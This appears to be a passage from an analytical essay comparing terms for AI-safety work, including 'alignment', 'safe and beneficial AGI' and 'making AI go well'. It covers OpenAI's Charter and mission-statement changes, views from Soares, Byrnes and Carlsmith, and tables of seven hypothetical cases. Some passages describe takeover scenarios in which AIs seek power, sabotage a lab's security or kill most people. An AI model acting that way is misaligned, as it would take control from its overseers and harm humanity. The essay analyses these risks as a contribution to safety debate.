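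"Alignment" has an advantage over "safety" because an AI that does nothing useful can count as safe but not as aligned. But Christiano's sense of the word still doesn't express Soares's larger hope, since an AI can sincerely try to do something pointless. Soares needs a meaning close to Yudkowsky's, and he admits that the word is "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he may soon need another word.

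Wide use of a technical term can also have benefits, however. When "value alignment" was still new, an online commenter suggested that MIRI could use it to interest companies. A firm with a stock-trading program that rewrites its own code would want proof that the rewritten program still tried to make money, whatever the firm thought about the fate of humanity. Researchers could do much of the relevant mathematics without first agreeing that AI might kill everyone.

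Something like this did happen after GPT-3. Companies needed models that follow instructions, and they paid many more people to work on the problem than had ever worked on it out of fear. Jha and colleagues agree that some techniques, such as filtering a model's training data, can help with several kinds of alignment at once. The benefit depends on whether methods for today's models will work on much more capable ones, which Krueger doubts. If they won't, the word's popularity has mainly made a hard problem look nearly solved.

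People who want to keep using the word "alignment" can reduce the confusion by saying who or what the AI is aligned with. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers state both what they are aligning and what they are aligning it to. The claim "this model usually follows its user's instructions" is less impressive than "this model is aligned", but a listener can check it.

### The seven cases

The table shows, for the first five cases, whether preventing the event belongs to alignment and, for the last two, whether the outcome counts as success.

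| Case | Intent (Christiano) | Value (Russell) | Outcome (Bensinger) | Whole topic (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Self-driving car crashes | No | No | No | No |
| (b) Bank's model lends unfairly | No | Yes, if the applicants' values count | No | No |
| (c) AGI kills most people against its designers' wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (d) AGI carries out a murderer's plan | No | Depends on whose values | Only if its developers meant well | Yes |
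| (e) Obedient AIs leave people without influence | No | Depends on whose values | Hardly | Yes, taken literally |
| (f) Sealed AGI does nothing | Depends on its motives | No | No | No |
| (g) Nobody builds AGI | No | No | No | No |

The crash in case (a) comes from a fault in the car's perception, not its aims. Bensinger and Yudkowsky exclude it from alignment because they have much more capable systems in mind. Only the behavioural meaning that spread after GPT-3 includes the crash, since the car did not behave as intended. By that meaning, the bank's model in case (b) may be perfectly aligned, because the bank is happy with it.

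In case (d), the AGI is intent-aligned with the murderer. It would also count as aligned under the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe if the murderer were the only human player, because the robot's reward would then be whatever he values. An AGI that also weighed his victims' values would refuse. If the developers meant the AGI in case (d) to refuse, it is aligned with its user but misaligned with its developers, so "aligned" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies with whom.

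The sealed AGI of case (f) is about as safe as an AGI can be, but it isn't a success for alignment. It might want to help, and so be intent aligned without benefiting anyone, or it might want to kill everyone. Nobody outside the box could tell which, so the case also shows that alignment is distinct from assurance.

If nobody ever builds AGI, as in case (g), there is nothing to align and the alignment problem stays unsolved. People who care about alignment can still accept such a world. Großmann quotes MIRI's view that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. MIRI sees a world without AGI as temporary, and how long anyone should be willing to wait depends on what they hope to eventually get from AGI.

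## "Safe and beneficial AGI" and other names for the whole project

Most names for work on advanced AI refer only to what people want to avoid, but "safe and beneficial AGI" also refers to what they hope to gain. Drug regulators similarly ask whether a medicine is both safe and effective, so they wouldn't approve a sugar pill as a cancer treatment even though it is safe. Likewise, an AGI that does nothing may be safe without being beneficial.

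OpenAI helped make the phrase "safe and beneficial AGI" familiar, and Byrnes uses it for the whole project. Others prefer plainer phrases such as "making AI go well" or "navigating the transition to AGI".

### What OpenAI wrote

"Safe and beneficial AGI" comes from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that The Next Web (2018) quoted on 10 April 2018. The Charter's mission sentence commits OpenAI only to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The phrase appears in the next sentence, as what OpenAI hoped to build to achieve that mission: "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI added that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

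The rest of the Charter explains "safe" and "beneficial". OpenAI promised to use its influence so that AGI benefits everyone and doesn't "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This would typically happen when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

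OpenAI soon used the phrase more loosely. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019, it described its overall mission as "ensuring the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". Building such AGI had previously been a means to the mission, and "adoption" was a new addition. OpenAI had also written earlier that it "will attempt to" build safe and beneficial AGI, but its *Our vision for the future of AGI* states, "We are building safe and beneficial AGI".

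OpenAI may now be moving away from the phrase. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), left it out and described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He used "AGI" only twice, whereas the much shorter Charter uses it twelve times. OpenAI's policy agenda that June described the mission in the same way (OpenAI, 2026).

### The missing "safely"

In early 2026, several writers reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission statement. They were right about one document, the annual tax return in which an American charity has to describe its mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. At first, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology". It added "safely" in the return for 2022, which describes AI that "safely benefits humanity", and kept this wording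 for 2023. The return for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, describes the mission in a single sentence that doesn't mention safety.

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of nonprofits, drew attention to the change in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* and took it as a sign that OpenAI now cares more about profit than about safety. Gioino (2026) claimed in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" had been in every earlier return. By her own list, the word was in only two of them, though all the earlier ones mentioned "safe" AI.

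The one-sentence mission is nearly identical to the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which never contained "safely". OpenAI (2024) had also described this wording as part of its 2019 reorganisation, when it planned to achieve the mission mainly by trying to build "safe AGI" and sharing the benefits. For several years OpenAI had two mission statements. The tax return now matches the Charter, but the return for 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, still contains the words "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work.

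The deletion still matters. Willison points out that the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. According to Ebrahim, the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring require the for-profit company's board to consider only the mission, not money, when it decides on safety and security. He thinks it will be hard to hold a board accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. The short version still rules out an AGI that kills everyone, since that would not benefit humanity. But suppose a chatbot helps a hundred million people and drives a few hundred to suicide. A board could argue that the chatbot benefits humanity overall, and critics would have to rely on the word "all" to answer.

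### Byrnes's whole and part

Byrnes sometimes uses "safe and beneficial AGI" for the larger project, and "AGI safety" for the part where people try to make AGIs that don't kill everyone. He also calls the larger project "awesome post-AGI utopia", more casually. Having two terms lets someone work full time on preventing disaster without implying that nothing else matters.

"Safe and beneficial AGI" doesn't quite fit the whole project, because it describes a kind of machine. If one company builds a safe and beneficial AGI while five competitors build dangerous ones, the first company has built what the phrase describes, but the transition to advanced AI has not gone well. Treaties, courts and elections may matter as much to the outcome as the design of any AGI. The phrase is also as awkward a name for a field as "robust and beneficial AI" was.

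"AGI" also leaves out AI that transforms the world without being an AGI, such as a large collection of specialised systems that together could do most of the world's work. Byrnes considers this exclusion an advantage, because he doesn't expect such a future and isn't working on it. People who do expect it need another name for the whole project.

### Soares's argument against "safety"

Byrnes made his suggestion in reply to Soares, who had argued that people should drop the label "AI safety" if it makes them confuse safety with their real goal. Soares sees that goal as a near-optimal long-run future, and safety as only a proxy that is easier to aim at. He fears that if people name the project after the proxy, they may settle for a useless AGI or refuse every risk.

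Many people who want to survive AI don't share Soares's goal. They may see no need for superintelligence, or have no opinion about what should happen to distant galaxies. Survival is easier to agree on, and it comes first because people who are alive can still correct their mistakes about the long-run future. Soares partly agrees in practice, since he expects misaligned AGI to destroy humanity and wants researchers to slow down to allow more time for alignment work. For now, much the same work serves both his larger goal and survival.

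Soares himself calls making AGI safe "one part of the problem", which is more accurate than calling safety a "proxy". Exam results are a proxy for learning because a student can do well without learning much, or learn a lot and do badly. Safety is different because humanity can't have a wonderful future if it is extinct, though it could survive and have a mediocre one. Most people also want to stay alive for its own sake. People should replace a bad proxy, but if safety is part of the project, they can keep its name and give the whole project another one, as Byrnes does.

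Soares's claim about how the label affects people is harder to assess because he offers only his own impressions as evidence. A company that spends billions on a model is unlikely to settle for a useless one. The claim about caution has more support, since Anne Bouverot, while preparing the Paris summit, also thought that the word "safety" held people back.

Whether caution is excessive depends on how much danger it removes. If delaying AGI by one year lowered the chance that it kills everyone by one percentage point, the delay would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the delay would be worthwhile even if AGI could end death immediately. If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million lives, and getting cures for the main diseases a year earlier might save more. These figures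 count only people alive now. Soares also cares about everyone who might live later, and counting them makes the case for delay much stronger, because extinction would prevent all of those lives.

Even if safety is a proxy, that isn't enough reason to drop the word. Arden Koehler, of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that people and organisations trying to do good have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome. "Making AGI go well" is also a proxy in this sense. Soares's argument is a good reason not to call the whole project "AI safety", but people who work on preventing disaster can still use the name for their work.

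### Carlsmith's two goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats safety and benefits as separate goals and asks how they conflict. He uses *Safety* to mean avoiding a "loss of control", in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. He uses *Benefits* to mean gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty.

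Humanity currently has Safety without Benefits, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Carlsmith sees the core of the alignment problem as the fact that trying to get Benefits can lead to failure on Safety. Power is useful for so many goals that a wide variety of advanced AIs might have reasons to seize it. People make seizing power easier by giving AIs important work. An AI that does most of a laboratory's security work is well placed to sabotage that security, and AIs that run the police and the army already have the means to coerce people.

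Carlsmith calls achieving both goals "victory" and achieving only Safety "costly non-failure". He hopes for victory but thinks people should accept costly non-failure if necessary.

Victory doesn't require superintelligent agents. People might get most of the benefits from AIs with a narrow range of abilities, from fast AIs that are only somewhat smarter than people, or from human minds running on computers. If the slowest part of curing a disease is the clinical trial, a superintelligence might not produce a cure much sooner than these alternatives. Carlsmith says people *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics. They *solve* it if they can safely get the main benefits from the agents.

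The benefits Carlsmith cares about most are "transition benefits", which help people deal with the arrival of advanced AI. For example, a superintelligence might check whether the next generation of AI is safe, or help governments cooperate. So giving up benefits for safety could also mean giving up help with staying safe later.

Any developer can use Carlsmith's argument as an excuse to keep building more powerful AI. In its Charter, OpenAI gave a similar reason for staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", saying that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But Carlsmith's argument supports building a more capable AI only if people can use that AI safely, and a developer in a hurry may not know whether they can.

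Safety and Benefits together still fall short of the overarching project. Benefits only requires that *some* people could use superintelligence to do good, so both goals would be met even if a totalitarian regime controlled a superintelligence and used it to oppress everyone else. Carlsmith acknowledges this and describes safe access to superintelligent help as an intermediate goal on the way to a good future. He also warns against trying to "solve the whole future" in advance, and would rather put later generations in a position to do their part. People with very different ideals could support that approach, while Soares's near-optimal future requires some agreement about what is best.

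### "Making AI go well" and "navigating the transition"

80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping people work on "safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI", which it also called "making AGI go well". Its staff choose topics by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely the work is related to AI. Protection against pandemics can qualify, for instance, because AI may make biological attacks easier. But 80,000 Hours said its first priority was covering AI safety well.

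Some funders have also adopted wider names. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced in its *AI Program Update* (2025) that it had renamed its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". "Transformative AI" roughly means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The funder wanted to reflect the programme's full scope and correct misconceptions about it, but said that the vast majority of the work it funded still aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. EA Funds launched a "Transformative AI Fund" whose main focus is also global catastrophic risk.

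These funders have changed their names more than their priorities. The new names leave room for other work later, but someone who wants a grant to improve schools with AI could easily misunderstand what "Navigating Transformative AI" covers.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argues that the movement should adopt "the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well". This mission includes causes that "AI safety" doesn't normally cover. He lists the welfare and character of AI systems, AI persuasion, and the concentration of power in human hands among the neglected areas.

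Wei Dai's worry that a well-meaning AI might outpace people's moral judgement also belongs under this heading. The result could be terrible even without an accident, a murderer or a rebellious machine. People could overlook this risk if the name covers only those kinds of disaster.

"Making AI go well" covers the AI systems people already use, while "navigating the transition to AGI" is mainly about a future change. People also disagree about where the transition leads. The summary of Wiblin's 2026 interview with MacAskill, for example, refers to the "transition to superintelligence". "Transformative AI" has the advantage of including the collection of specialised systems that Byrnes leaves out.

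None of these phrases depends on a particular date, so when 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade" in its announcement early in 2026, it did not need to rename its work. The phrases also never had a precise meaning, so loose use does little to make them vaguer.

### Objections to the wide names

"Beneficial" doesn't specify who benefits. Suppose AGI doubles the world's income, but the owners of ten companies receive all of the increase. Average income rises, but most people are no better off. OpenAI's promises about broad benefits and concentrated power address this problem, and its *Built for broad benefit* repeats that the company wants to distribute the benefits as widely as possible. The phrase "safe and beneficial AGI" doesn't include these promises.

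Even "all of humanity" may be too narrow a group of beneficiaries. Carlsmith thinks AIs could well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If they are, confining, altering or deleting them may be seriously wrong, even when people benefit. "Making AI go well" doesn't specify who should benefit either, but at least it doesn't restrict the benefits to humans.

Another objection is that "safe and beneficial AGI" implies that somebody should build AGI. Defenders could reply that the phrase only sets a standard, as "safe and effective" does for medicines without implying that regulators should approve any particular drug. That reply works for the phrase alone, but OpenAI used the phrase to describe what it would attempt to build.

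The comparison with medicines also shows a risk in pairing "safe" with "beneficial". Regulators accept dangerous side effects if a drug's benefits are large enough. Chemotherapy can kill, but the patient who takes that risk is also the one who may be cured, and she can refuse. If a company accepts some risk of extinction in return for the benefits of AGI, it makes that choice for everyone. "Navigating the transition" is a little better, because someone can expect a transition without wanting it. "Making AI go well" is the most neutral of the three, since a treaty against AGI could be one way to do it.

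Companies can also use these names to promote themselves. Altman wrote that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in "universal prosperity". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that his principles also serve to justify the company's unusual business decisions. Altman contrasts a future where a few companies control superintelligence with one where ordinary people have power, but if people get that power through OpenAI's products, OpenAI can remain a central provider.

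This doesn't show that Altman is insincere, because a company that sincerely wanted to benefit everyone would also need chips and money. But outsiders can't judge his sincerity from words like "beneficial", or from the plainer phrases. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends "a gradual transition to a world with AGI" and gives this as the company's reason for wanting to deploy successively more powerful systems. The Charter's promise to stop competing is more informative than these phrases, because outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI kept it. Altman's principles don't repeat that promise, though he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with other AGI projects.

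The last objection is that names this broad give researchers no guidance. "Intent alignment" describes a property that an AI should have, while "making AI go well" could mean anything from studying neural networks to reforming the tax system. 80,000 Hours' question helps only people who already have a view about what is likely to go wrong, because someone who expects an AI takeover would answer it differently from someone who fears a human dictator.

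A wide name doesn't help researchers decide what to work on. That is a good reason not to use one for a research field, but the overarching project isn't a research field. "Public health" is a useful name for what vaccines, clean water and restaurant inspections have in common, even though it doesn't help a biologist decide which vaccine to develop. People who use a wide name for the project still need narrower names for the work within it.

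### The seven cases

As before, the first five answers in the table are about prevention and the last two are about success. Carlsmith writes about superintelligence, so his column is for versions of these cases in which the AGIs are superintelligent.

| Case | "Safe and beneficial AGI" | Carlsmith's Safety and Benefits | "Making AI go well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Self-driving car crashes | Only if an AGI is driving | No | Yes, but rarely a priority |
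| (b) Bank's model lends unfairly | Only if an AGI assesses the loans | No | Yes, but rarely a priority |
| (c) AGI kills most people against its designers' wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (d) AGI carries out a murderer's plan | Yes | No, because its user intended it | Yes |
| (e) Obedient AIs leave people without influence | Yes, if everyone is supposed to benefit | No, if people hand over power voluntarily | Yes |
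| (f) Sealed AGI does nothing | No | Costly non-failure | No |
| (g) Nobody builds AGI | No | Costly non-failure, unless the benefits come another way | People disagree |

Carlsmith excludes cases (d) and (e) because he wants to study AIs that seek power against people's intentions. He agrees that voluntarily giving power to AIs can turn out badly, but he treats it as a different problem.

The sealed AGI in case (f) counts as a success for "AGI safety" but not for "safe and beneficial AGI", because it benefits nobody. A pass/fail test for "safe and beneficial AGI" therefore fails both the sealed AGI and the one that kills most people in case (c). This is a serious weakness, because people can still decide to open the box later, while the deaths are permanent. Carlsmith's separate goals distinguish the two cases, since the sealed AGI achieves one of the goals and the AGI in case (c) achieves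 neither. People lose less by leaving the AGI sealed if they can get similar benefits elsewhere, for example from specialised AI systems that are already curing most diseases.

Case (g), in which nobody ever builds AGI, is harder. Taken literally, the goal of "safe and beneficial AGI" has not been met, because there is no AGI. OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity is more ambiguous. A world without AGI trivially satisfies the mission if it means that any AGI that exists must benefit everyone, but not if it is a promise to deliver the benefits. The Charter's next sentence, about attempting to build AGI, makes the second reading more likely.

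Soares would welcome a delay, but he would see it as a great loss if superintelligence were never built. Carlsmith could still call case (g) a victory if people got the main benefits another way, such as from human minds running on computers. "Navigating the transition to AGI" hardly applies, because the transition never happens.

"Making AI go well" still applies if AGI is never built, but it doesn't specify whether that outcome is good. Someone who expected AGI to cure ageing would think AI had gone badly, while someone who thought AGI had a one in three chance of killing everyone would be relieved. These two people can work together under the same name until the decision about whether to build AGI has to be made.
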